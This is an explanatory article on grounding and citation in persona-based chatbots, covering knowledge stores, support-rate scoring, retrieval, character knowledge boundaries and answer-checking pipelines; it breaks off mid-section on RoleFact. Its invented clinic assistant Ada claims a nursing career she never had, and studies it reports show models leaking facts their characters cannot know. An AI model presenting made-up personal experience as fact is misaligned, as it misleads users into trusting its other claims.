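# Grounding and citation in persona-based conversational assistants

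## Personas, knowledge stores and supported claims

A persona-based conversational assistant is a language model that speaks to users as a particular character or person, such as a named helper on a company's website, a doctor, a detective from a novel or a living celebrity. People ask these assistants for facts as well as companionship, and the assistants, like other language models, sometimes make facts up. A common remedy is to give the model a collection of documents and let it state only what those documents support. Whether this works for a persona depends a good deal on what "support" means. The term is harder to apply to a character than to a search engine because a character also talks about itself.

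The persona is the identity, role or manner of speaking that a developer or user gives the model through a prompt (written instructions that come before the conversation) or further training. Sun, Zhan and Such (2024), in *Building Better AI Agents*, distinguish it from personality. Bravery and cleverness fit both Sherlock Holmes and Hermione Granger, so a model given only those traits might switch between the two characters, whereas a persona specifies which one is speaking. Many researchers use the word more loosely and count a tone alone as a persona.

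Some general assistants are given only a tone. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling personas from inside the model, defines a "humorous" persona as a tendency towards playful, light-hearted or witty language. Domino's Pizza gave its ordering assistant, Dom, a friendly and efficient manner to suit the brand. Even an assistant without such instructions has a character of sorts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, in the internal activity of three models and located the default assistant among them.

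An expert role also implies knowledge. Sun and colleagues give the examples of a judge and an ophthalmologist, who needs to know about eye diseases. The instruction "you are an ophthalmologist" does not supply that knowledge. *mimeo* (2026) reviews a study of 162 personas and four model families in which adding a persona line did not reliably improve accuracy. An analysis of 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions found that answers sounded more expert but were less clear.

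Fictional characters, such as Harry Potter, and famous real people both come with a body of text that establishes who they are. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, puts them in one class for that reason. For questions of reliability it is better to keep them apart, because an assistant that gets a detail wrong while playing a real person makes a false statement about somebody, whereas a mistake about Harry Potter annoys readers of the books. Recent work also covers people with no biography to draw on, such as the social media influencers in *From Memory to Behavior* (2026). One assistant can combine several kinds of persona. For example, a Socrates who tutors a student in philosophy is an expert, a historical figure and a companion who adapts to one user.

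### Where the answers come from

Model memory is what a model learned in training and can state without consulting any document. Technical papers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is less reliable about obscure people. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked several models for short biographies and checked each statement against Wikipedia. For the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the share of supported statements fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer. Models have changed greatly since then, but *From Memory to Behavior* still warns that training data may hold too little about obscure individuals for a language model to judge impersonations of them well. A Sherlock Holmes persona can rely on model memory for most of what it needs, but a clinic's assistant cannot, because the clinic's opening hours were probably never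 in the training data or have changed since.

The knowledge store is the collection of documents or facts that the developers want the assistant to answer from, such as a clinic's leaflets, a set of novels or somebody's letters. Whoever assembles it also decides, in effect, what counts as a supported answer. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) had a model add explanations and sympathy to 300 doctors' replies from an online forum, then checked the resulting claims against different sources. The doctors' original replies supported about 93% of the claims, while a large collection of medical literature supported 63%. True claims failed mainly because the collection lacked relevant passages. The researchers had already removed Wikipedia from it because searches for medical evidence occasionally returned the plots of films and television programmes.

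In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the knowledge store for passages relevant to the user's message, often using some of the earlier conversation as well, and gives them to the model, which then writes its answer. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) extended the method from answering single questions to dialogue, where the search has to take several turns into account. Human evaluators found substantially less invented knowledge in the replies. Chen and colleagues note that models that accept very long inputs can sometimes skip the search and take in a whole novel. Neither approach prevents the model from filling a gap with something it learned in training. Grounding is the more demanding aim of making an answer's claims depend on the supplied evidence.

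### Supported, true, and true to the character

In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) gave a practical reason for aiming at support rather than truth. They said that no available control or training objective could ensure that a dialogue system was truthful, but that one could try for the "more limited goal" of staying faithful to documents that people already trust.

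Later that year, Rashkin and a larger group turned the idea into a standard for human judges, "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). The support test in use today descends from it. A judge first asks whether the statement is intelligible in its context and, if so, whether one could fairly put "according to this source" in front of it. The standard applies only to output about the external world, which matters a good deal when the speaker is a character.

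A claim is supported if a careful reader would say it follows from the supplied evidence, whether or not it is true. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, applied this rule strictly and classed a reply as hallucinated if the supplied text could not verify it, "even if it is true in the real world". By the same rule, a claim is supported even when the assistant is repeating an error from its knowledge store.

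A persona's replies can also be judged on fidelity to the character. In an example from *FURINA* (2025), a test of role-playing models, a user tells Harry Potter how surprising it is that he was in Hufflepuff. The right reply corrects the user, since Harry was in Gryffindor. The prompt does not mention this fact, and it does not describe the real world, but any reader of the books would consider it a mistake to accept the user's claim.

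The three properties are completely separate in an artificial case where a Charles Darwin persona's store contains only a genetics textbook from the early 1990s.

| Claim by the Darwin persona | Supported by the store | True in the world | True to the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have about 100,000 genes. | Yes, as an estimate common at the time | No, the count of protein-coding genes is nearer 20,000 | No, the word "gene" is later than Darwin |
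| Astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930. | No | Yes | No, Darwin died in 1882 |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | No | No | Yes |

With a better-chosen store that includes *On the Origin of Species*, the claim that species change through natural selection is supported, true and in character.

The aether example comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether the historical figure would have endorsed them. Some of the categories contain modern truths outside the character's knowledge boundary, the limit of what the character could know. According to *Staying In Character* (2026), tests of role-playing mostly check whether a reply matches the persona, and much less often whether the character should know the facts in it.

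Playing a character seems, for the most part, not to change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and separate true statements from false ones, and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then trained a large Llama model on 300 in-character answers for each persona. False beliefs from the persona's period moved up the scale by only 0.05, and when a challenger objected that many experts disagree, the model stood by such a belief 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised that to 62%, with a shift of 0.124 on the scale. The researchers concede that their probes may track something like coherence rather than belief. Still, when a lightly trained or simply prompted Darwin persona affirms the aether, the persona is working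 as intended, and its false statement is weak evidence that the model lacks the correct information.

### What a store can check

Most of what a persona tells a user is a claim about the world ("the vaccine can leave your arm sore"), a claim about the persona itself ("in my years as a nurse"), or an expression of opinion or sympathy ("that sounds exhausting").

A knowledge store is meant to support claims about the world, but some claims need rewording before anyone can check them. Advice such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" cannot be true or false, but it rests on a medical claim. Huang and colleagues convert such sentences into statements and check those. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Leaving out advice is reasonable for a general-purpose measure but a poor fit for a clinic, where bad advice can hurt someone.

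Expressions of opinion and sympathy contain no claims to check, or none that a leaflet could settle. *MedScore* gives "Your pain can be very tiring" as an example of bedside manner. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a study of empathy in replies to patients, evaluates empathy and medical facts separately. It uses one prompt to compare the empathy of two replies, and a separate procedure to extract the medical facts and test whether a given text entails them. This separation is sound as long as the sympathetic wording makes no medical claim. "Don't worry, it always clears up in a week" is meant kindly, but it also gives a prognosis, which needs checking.

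Claims about the persona itself are difficult to support. An ordinary knowledge store has no entry on the assistant's career, so it can't support a claim such as "in my years as a nurse". Parts of such a claim may still be checkable. *PICon* (2026), a framework for interrogating personas, breaks their answers into small factual claims. If a persona names an employer, the framework generates the claim that this company is a real organisation. Checking that claim can expose an invented hospital, but it can't establish that the persona worked at a real one. Checking for consistency doesn't help much either. Sun and colleagues observe that a persona-based model may be consistently wrong about its own occupation, so detectors that look for contradictions between answers miss the error.

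A first-person statement can match its source and still be false, because "I" now refers to a different speaker. Some of the doctors' replies behind the *MedScore* answers contained remarks about the doctor's own dealings with the patient. When the rewritten answers repeated these remarks, the automatic checker marked them as true because the words were in the source. A chatbot that copies "I spoke to your doctor" from a physician's reply is making a false claim, even if the physician's statement was accurate.

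Human conversation is full of personal opinions, experiences and feelings, and models learned from it. Dziri and colleagues examined three collections of dialogues in which one speaker had a text to draw on, and found that such talk was the largest source of unsupported replies, at 51% to 62% depending on the collection. In one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues found first-person language in 44% of the training replies, while only 23% followed from the evidence according to an automatic test. Their solution was to prohibit all invented personal traits, even "I love dogs, too!". This rule takes little away from an encyclopaedic assistant, but it removes much of what defines a persona.

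### The support rate, and what to divide by

To score a whole answer, Min and colleagues split it into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Earlier tests had required everything in a sentence to have support, so that one bad detail sank the rest. The support rate is

support rate = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

and the calculation has outlasted the models of 2023. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates it, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the precision half of its score. It assumes that support is beyond dispute, that the documents in the store do not contradict one another, and that every claim weighs the same. It also rewards brevity, since an assistant that makes one safe statement scores 100%. Song and colleagues therefore combine it with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, relative to what is typical for the task.

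In an invented example, a clinic's assistant called Ada has the manner of an experienced nurse and answers from a set of leaflets. When a patient asks about the flu vaccine, Ada remarks that nobody enjoys needles and makes six checkable claims. The remark about needles expresses sympathy, so it does not count as a claim.

| Ada's claim | About | In the leaflets? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic vaccinates on Tuesdays and Thursdays. | The world | Yes |
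| The injected vaccine cannot give you flu. | The world | Yes |
| A sore arm is common for a day or two. | The world | Yes |
| The clinic postpones the injection if you have a high temperature. | The world | Yes |
| Flu viruses change from year to year. | The world | No, though it is true |
| I gave hundreds of these injections in my years as a nurse. | Ada | No |

The last claim counts as checkable because it has a definite answer. Ada is software and has never given an injection. Four of the six claims have support, a rate of 67%. If the tester counts only claims about the world, the rate is four out of five, or 80%. Dziri and colleagues also treat unsupported feelings as hallucinations, so a tester as strict as they are would add the remark about needles and get four out of seven, or 57%.

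Huang and colleagues used three methods to extract claims from the same medical answers, yielding averages of 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer. Checking these claims against the medical literature gave scores of 45%, 63% and 65%. The longest list contained many fragments and unverifiable remarks. The shortest was cleaner but left out a lot of medical information, and the researchers attribute its slightly higher score to the smaller number of claims in the denominator.

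An assistant without a persona makes so few self-descriptions that the decision about them hardly matters, but an assistant with a persona makes them by design. As long as the store contains nothing about Ada, the overall rate is the rate for claims about the world multiplied by the share of claims that concern the world, which here is 4/5 × 5/6 = 4/6. If Ada made three more claims about the nursing career, the overall rate would fall to 4/9, or 44%, with every medical statement unchanged. Someone comparing Ada with a plain version of the same assistant could then wrongly conclude that the persona had made the medical statements less well supported, when the lower rate came only from Ada's claims about itself.

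Leaving out the career claim gives 80%, which is the fairer measure of how well Ada keeps to the leaflets, but it omits her invented nursing career, which may be what persuades a patient to believe the rest. The clinic cannot fix this by writing Ada's life story into a profile and adding that to the store. The career claim would then be supported and in character, and the overall rate would rise to five out of six, or 83%, even though Ada was never a nurse. It is safer to report the two kinds of claim separately, with the counts. Four of the five claims about the world were supported, and the one claim about Ada was not.

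## Retrieving evidence and limiting what a character may know

Ada can keep to the clinic's leaflets only if the software finds the right leaflet. This takes several steps, and each can fail in its own way. A character adds another problem, because the software must sometimes withhold a true and relevant fact from the model.

### Splitting the documents and searching them

Developers first split each document into passages, so that the search can pick out the few relevant to a user's message. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length. A cut might separate "do not take this if you are pregnant" from the name of the medicine, or a character's outburst from the event that provoked it. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, attribute some of the details that role-playing models invent to fixed-length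 splitting. Their splitter sets the passage length to that of the document's longest paragraph, overlaps neighbouring passages by half, and attaches to each passage the headings it falls under. On 450 questions about 15 fictional characters, the search returned passages that were closer to the questions than with a standard splitter. The gain was 7% with one search model but only 0.1% with another, and a passage can be close to a question without containing the answer.

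The search usually uses keywords or embeddings. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Its standard formula is BM25. In embedding search, a model turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the software returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An embedding can connect a patient's "jab" with a leaflet's "vaccination", which BM25 can't do.

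Embeddings can also miss very simple matches. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 50,000 short documents about what imaginary people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. BM25 came close to a perfect score, while leading embedding models had trouble getting even 20% of the right documents into their first 100 results. Replacing the items in a 46-document version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", cut BM25's score by more than 89% and that of one of the embedding models by 38.9%.

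Part of the explanation is geometric. Suppose a store has n documents and that, for every possible set of k documents, some query should return that set. If C(n, k) is the number of such sets, and the worst right document must outscore the best wrong one by 2γ, each vector needs at least

d ≥ log C(n, k) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

numbers. With a million documents and γ = 0.1, that means at least 12 numbers for sets of two and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Large embeddings have about 4,000, so a clinic or a novel will seldom reach the limit. The 46 documents fit into vectors of 12 numbers when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, yet the best trained model still put fewer than 60% of the right documents in its first two results. For small stores, then, the weakness lies more in how the models embed text than in the length of the vectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received all 46 documents at once,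 matched all 1,000 queries correctly. A language model that rereads and reorders the results can therefore repair many errors, as long as the first search has found the passage at all.

### Turning talk into a query

A patient who has asked Ada about the flu vaccine might then write "and for my daughter?" No leaflet matches those words. The software can search with the latest message, search with the whole conversation, or have a model rewrite the message as a standalone question. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a shared test of language software, describes rewriting as a dominant approach in conversational question answering. The rewriting prompt in *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations with retrieval, tells the model to stay close to the user's words and add no new terms. This is sensible, since a model that changed "my daughter" to "my baby" would send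 the search to the wrong leaflet. Another entry in the same test, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), joined the user's last message to a rewrite by GPT-5.2 and got better results than with either alone. It also combined keyword and embedding search.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) measured how much worse a system without such rewriting answers when a question is spread over a conversation. A simulated user revealed 750 questions, each requiring several facts, one clue at a time. Across ten language models and seven search methods, answer scores were 11.7% lower than for the full question when the system searched with all the user's messages, and 16.3% lower when it searched with only the latest.

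Much of the decline came from the wording. The researchers put all the clues for a question into one message, which kept the information but changed the phrasing. The share of needed passages that appeared in BM25's first five results fell from 45.6% to 18.6%, and for a standard embedding search it fell from 62.6% to 51.9%. Answer quality fell much less for three methods that first had a language model pick out names or keywords. Wording matters for personas because people are chattier with a friendly nurse than with a search box.

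Finding more of the needed passages did not guarantee better answers either. Searching with each new message found 61.0% of them over the whole conversation, compared with 56.7% when searching with the full question, yet the answers were worse. The model could see the earlier messages but only the passages from the current search. By the fourth turn, it could no longer see a passage found in the second, unless it had repeated the contents in a reply. Developers who want a persona to build on earlier evidence need to keep that evidence in the input or search for it again.

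### Deciding whether to search, and in which store

Some turns need no search. If a patient writes "thanks, that's a relief", a search for the five best passages will still return five passages. Park and colleagues describe a user asking Tanjiro Kamado, the hero of a Japanese comic, whether he feels comfortable starting a conversation with someone he is interested in. The search found a passage about how his nostrils flare in front of his favourite food, and the model included both details in its answer.

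Skipping the search is risky too. An assistant that treats "See you Friday, then" as just a goodbye may miss that Ada's clinic vaccinates only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, lists turn-by-turn decisions about retrieval among the newer lines of work.

Park and colleagues search every time but add a check, in which a language model judges whether each passage allows an inference about the character's attitude to the question. They gave the 15 characters a personality questionnaire and compared the resulting four-letter types with the types members of the public had voted for. With GPT-4.1, 85% of the letters matched, up from 65% with plain retrieval. This is evidence that the characters are plausible, but not that the documents support their answers, since the documents usually don't state them. If no passage passes the check,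 the method uses the most similar ones, which can again include passages that don't indicate the character's attitude, such as the one about flaring nostrils.

Software also has to keep facts about the persona apart from facts about the world. If Ada's invented life story sits in the same index as the leaflets, a question about side effects might retrieve an anecdote from her nursing career, and the model might treat it as medical evidence. Separate stores, or a label on each passage, prevent this. Web pages about fictional characters also need cleaning, because a character that retrieves its own popularity poll is likely to start talking about itself as fiction. Park and colleagues had people remove these polls and editors' speculation from their pages, and rewrite the rest from the character's point of view.

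### Facts that the character could not know

Ordinary grounding supplies facts that the model lacks, but software that plays a character often also has to keep the model from using facts the character wouldn't know. Researchers call a reply that uses such facts character hallucination, even if the reply is true.

The earlier *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether characters know only what they should at a given point in their story. It has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character placed at a particular moment. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, should not know whom he will marry. GPT-4 Turbo played the characters on a sample of 600 questions and also graded the replies, using notes on what each character had experienced.

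Without retrieval, the model handled 46.5% of the questions about future events correctly. Plain retrieval lowered this to 33.5%, because searching for the answer to a question about Harry's future finds a passage that reveals what he should not know yet. Restricting the search to earlier events raised the figure to only 50.0%, probably because the model had learned the plots in training and removing the passages did not remove that knowledge. The figure rose to 92.5% with a method in which the model first identifies when the event happens and whether the character was there, then adds a warning to the role-playing prompt.

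A character can draw on knowledge it shouldn't have from either the model's input text or the model's memory. Developers can control the input much more directly.

### Tagging facts by who can know them

*Staying In Character*, published in June 2026, presents ReverieMem, a memory system for characters from novels. It stores each fact as a short statement, with the cause if the novel gives one, the scene it comes from and a list of the characters who can know it. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for instance, Stangerson, who travelled with Drebber, and Jefferson Hope, who followed them, can know that Drebber went to Euston Station. A fact can also be public within an organisation, as Phileas Fogg's photograph is at the Reform Club, or known to everyone in the story's world. A language model drafts the lists and the researchers check them against the scenes.

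When a user asks a character a question, the software first retrieves summaries of scenes the character attended, written in the first person. The model uses these to generate narrower questions, and the software searches only the facts that the character can know. In the test, it also excluded anything from later in the story. The search repeats until the material supports an answer or the software reaches a limit. If the material never supports an answer, the model is instructed to admit the gap in the character's voice.

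The researchers tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them, and the right choice for the other 1,944 was "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". In one of the latter, Dr Seward in *Dracula* is asked whom his friend Lucy imitated in private. Lucy wrote about it in her diary, and nothing suggests that Seward had learned of it by then. BookWorld, an earlier system that builds characters from novels, answered anyway and named the wrong person.

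All the methods used GPT-5 mini. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean of the two accuracies, a (on answerable questions) and r (on questions to refuse):

combined score = 4,386 ÷ (2,442/a + 1,944/r)

A method that answers everything or refuses everything therefore scores badly.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Refused when it should | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
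| Plain RAG | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem, all facts visible to everyone | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem, visibility lists shuffled | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Plain RAG nearly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model got right, but the model then refused only one in ten of the questions it should have refused. Two more elaborate retrieval methods did about the same. The last two rows use the same facts and differ only in who can see them, so the accuracy of the lists matters. Restricting the search even helped with answerable questions, perhaps because it left fewer distracting facts. The method used only 7.4% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per reply than a version with a single search.

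The comparison with other systems probably makes ReverieMem look better than it is, though. The visibility lists that control its search also determine which questions count as answerable, so a mistaken list would affect the system and the answer key in the same way. The researchers checked the lists and the answer key themselves, and leave independent annotation to future work. They also haven't tested unreliable narrators or witnesses who contradict each other, where it is much harder to say what a character knows.

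### Recognising a boundary and obeying it

Visibility lists control what the model receives, but not what it already learned in training. The *CHARM* benchmark (Han, Park and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether models avoid revealing things they learned in training that a character wouldn't know. It has 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Historical characters face questions about modern things, such as smartphones, and about people from outside their world.

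The benchmark tests recognition and obedience separately, with 680 questions for recognition and 1,332 for obedience. For example, a model playing Shakespeare first answers yes or no to "Do you know Beth Harmon?" (Harmon is the chess prodigy in the drama *The Queen's Gambit*). In a separate run, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess, and the correct choice is "I cannot answer that question".

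| Model | Recognised the boundary | Declined the factual question | Recognised it but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

All six models recognised the boundary and answered anyway more often than they answered without recognising it. The kind of boundary made a large difference for the newer models. GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary and answered anyway in 4.5% of cases about modern things but 87.8% of cases about people from outside the character's world. A question about a smartphone battery is plainly out of place in Shakespeare's time, but nothing in a question about a chess teacher sounds modern.

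Han and colleagues attribute many of these answers to facts that the model knows and fails to hold back. To check this, they also questioned the model as the right character, for example by having it play Beth Harmon and asking who taught her chess. GPT-5.5 had recognised the boundary and still picked the true answer as the wrong character in 519 cases, and it answered correctly as the right character in 510 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly as the right character in all 388 of its cases.

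The explanation fits GPT-4o less well. In about 570 cases involving people from outside the character's world, it recognised the limit on the character's knowledge but answered anyway. It picked the true answer in only 60 of these cases and mostly chose a false one, so it was usually guessing in character rather than revealing a fact. The instructions may also have encouraged it to answer, because they told it to "select the correct answer" as well as the one the character would most likely give.

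The order of the questions also mattered. When GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no question first in the same conversation, it declined 80.6% of the factual questions about outsiders, up from 10.4%. The researchers caution that the model may simply have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". That may be good enough for a developer, since asking about the boundary first takes little extra work, but the test covered only one model and one kind of boundary.

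### When the forbidden fact is in the prompt

Games and simulations often give a model the full state of a scene, including things its character did not notice. Zhang's *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (October 2026) tested whether such facts affect what the character says and does. In psychology, the "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when reasoning about someone who knows less.

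The study has 480 scenes. In a typical scene, a character stands near two people discussing where they hid an object. According to the prompt, the character cannot hear them or does not speak their language. A companion then asks the character what the two people said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and hiding place. Zhang counted the replies that mentioned the scene's own hidden fact and subtracted those that mentioned the twin's, to correct for lucky guesses. A result of 100 percentage points would mean the character always revealed the secret.

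Across 11 open-weight models, the result was 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked separately what the character could perceive. A second set of scenes, with newly invented characters, gave 61 points for hidden actions and 72 for private messages.

The secrets also influenced the models' choices. Four models had to choose between two places to search, and when Zhang moved the hidden object from one place to the other, how often they chose the first place changed by 49 to 63 percentage points. So a game character could walk straight to an object it had no way of knowing about, even if it said nothing wrong.

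Most of the six proprietary models kept the secrets. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. They still passed on about 99% of the facts that their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character speaks, but more reasoning before the reply cut that to 3. Reasoning rarely helped the open-weight models.

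Good behaviour in one prompt format did not always carry over to another. Zhang swapped parts of the prompt between two formats but kept the boundary the same. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene information changed. Qwen 3.8 27B went from 9 to 68 when only the description of the character changed. With all the changes together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. Developers should therefore test a character again after tidying up its prompt.

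Removing the secret from the input was the most reliable remedy. Zhang replaced each event that the character could not perceive with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away". Averaged over hearing, understanding, sight and private messages, the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and their characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the whole event also kept the secret, but the characters mentioned the visible part in only 32% of replies, against 100% with the replacement. Asking a model to do the filtering worked less well. Qwen 3.8 27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who understood Japanese.

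This kind of filtering needs a correct record of who perceived what. A game usually keeps one, but a novel needs something like ReverieMem's visibility lists. The filtering also worked so completely because the secrets were arbitrary, and no model could have learned in training that a particular glove was in a particular church. Models do learn facts about the real world in training, so a Darwin persona whose store ends in 1882 can still mention Pluto.

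## Writing, checking and declining answers from evidence

A model can always answer from its training, so developers also need some control over the answer itself. The strictest method lets the software choose only among answers a person has already given. The loosest gives the model documents and tells it to use nothing else.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Where it breaks |
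|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a prewritten answer | A question and a fixed set of answers | One of those answers, word for word | Writing or recording every answer in advance | No answer fits, or the software picks the wrong one |
| Facts first, voice afterwards | A list of supported facts | A new reply built on the list | Several model calls before each reply | The final rewrite adds something |
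| Checking a draft | A finished reply and the evidence | The reply without its unsupported claims | At least one check per claim | The checker errs, or the search missed the evidence |
| Training for faithfulness | Pairs of better and worse replies | A model that keeps to its evidence more often | Training, sometimes for each character | Nothing checks the individual reply |
| A bare instruction | Documents and a rule | A reply | Almost none | The model fills gaps from memory |

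### Answers that a person has already given

Leuski and Traum (2011), in *NPCEditor*, describe a program for building characters with a fixed set of lines. A writer enters everything the character can say and links each line to some sample questions. For a new question, the software could simply find the most similar sample and return the line that goes with it. NPCEditor instead uses the samples to estimate which words a suitable answer would contain, then looks for the line that fits the estimate best. The mismatch between a question Q and a line A is

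D(Q, A) = Σ P(w | Q) × log [P(w | Q) ÷ P(w | A)]

where the sum runs over all words w. P(w | Q) is the estimated probability of the word in an answer to Q, and P(w | A) is its probability judging by the line itself.

The researchers tested the method on the lines of SGT Blackwell, a virtual soldier who has talked with over 100,000 museum visitors. With 60 possible answers, the method's first choice was appropriate for 62% of the test questions, compared with 58% for matching questions to questions and 53% for a standard text classifier. Answers did not become significantly worse until the speech recogniser's word error rate passed 60%.

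Because a person writes every line, what the character says about itself can also be true. When visitors to the Boston Museum of Science asked a pair of virtual guides where they went to school, one replied that they couldn't go to school but were "the product of a lot of education". A writer could give Ada a similar line instead of having her claim a nursing career.

Museums have used the same software with recordings of real people. For *New Dimensions in Testimony*, Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) prepared prompts for over 2,000 contributions from a Holocaust survivor. After the first recordings, they used questions from people who talked to the recordings to plan a second round. The resulting set of about 1,700 utterances could answer 95% of visitors' questions, but the software returned an appropriate one only a little over two thirds of the time, so most failures came from choosing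 the wrong recording when a suitable one existed. In *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses*, Kolb and Kranzlmüller (2021) tested a German system by having 46 people question a recording of the survivor Abba Naor, who had answered more than 1,000 questions over five days of filming. Participants judged that 63% of the answers matched their questions, which was no better than the earlier system and below the project's minimum target of 90%.

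Playing the wrong recording can mislead visitors even though every sentence is authentic. In March of the Living's *The virtual Holocaust survivor*, Traum explains that everything visitors hear comes from the survivor, Pinchas Gutter, while the software decides which recording to play. A recorded "no, never" may be a true answer to one question but a false answer to another. Some of Kolb and Kranzlmüller's participants worried that visitors would blame the survivor, not the system, for a poor answer. The survivor may also have died and be unable to correct it. CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death* (2026) describes a hologram in use at the Illinois Holocaust Museum eight years after Elster died.

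Kolb and Kranzlmüller considered filling the gaps with generated answers but decided against it because artificial answers could put the credibility of the whole testimony at risk. In the German opinion piece *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, Ginsburg (2026) reports that the Social Democratic Party has used AI to give a voice to a woman whom the Nazis persecuted, and that other institutions plan AI avatars of witnesses. Ginsburg calls this a sacrilege.

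### Facts first, voice afterwards

A less restrictive method determines what a reply may contain before the model words it. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example, answers from the English Wikipedia in seven steps.

1. A model turns the conversation into a search query and notes whether the user wants something recent, something from a particular year or neither. The search returns three passages.
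2. The model extracts the relevant parts as bullet points.
3. Separately, the model answers the user from memory.
4. It splits that answer into claims that make sense on their own, with dates in place of phrases such as "last year". The software then searches for two passages about each claim.
5. The model decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or leave it open. Only supported claims survive.
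6. The model writes a draft from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. It criticises the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and mistakes about time, and rewrites it.

The answer from step 3, which the user never sees, is meant to contribute material that a search on the user's words would miss, for instance when somebody asks whether Apple will remain a big player in technology. About a third of the claims in these answers failed the check. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, the claims that passed made up 27% of those in the final replies, and the rest came from the first search.

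In conversations with simulated users on 60 topics, human judges found that Wikipedia supported 97.3% of WikiChat's claims, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4 alone. WikiChat's rate was 94.6% for the least-read articles. The researchers call this measure factual accuracy, though it measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

The separate step for style seems to have been worthwhile. Atlas, an older system in the comparison, mostly copied from the passages it retrieved. Wikipedia supported 88.8% of its claims, but it scored 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness, against WikiChat's 4.9. (GPT-4 gave these ratings.)

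These steps made WikiChat slow and expensive. An average reply took 26.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone, and cost roughly 70 cents, or about 20 cents per claim. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on records of the large one doing each step. This version merged the last two steps and skipped the written reasoning. It replied in 7.6 seconds, and Wikipedia supported 91.1% of its claims. Models have since become far faster and cheaper, but a pipeline like this still multiplies the cost of a reply by the number of model calls.

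The pipeline runs its checks in step 5 and does not check the finished wording, so its last steps are the weak point for a persona. A developer who wanted Ada to sound like an experienced nurse would put that instruction into step 6 or 7. If the model then turned "a sore arm is common" into "all my patients get a sore arm", the user would receive that sentence unchecked. A second check after the rewrite would catch it but add delay. Semnani and colleagues say that companion chatbots might not benefit from their pipeline.

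### Checking a draft fact by fact

Another option is to generate a reply first and then remove whatever fails a check. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RoleFact. A model writes a reply in character, using a short profile and scenes retrieved from the script. It then restates the reply as single facts in the third person, with names instead of pronouns, so "I never trusted him" might become "Harry Potter never trusted Draco Malfoy".

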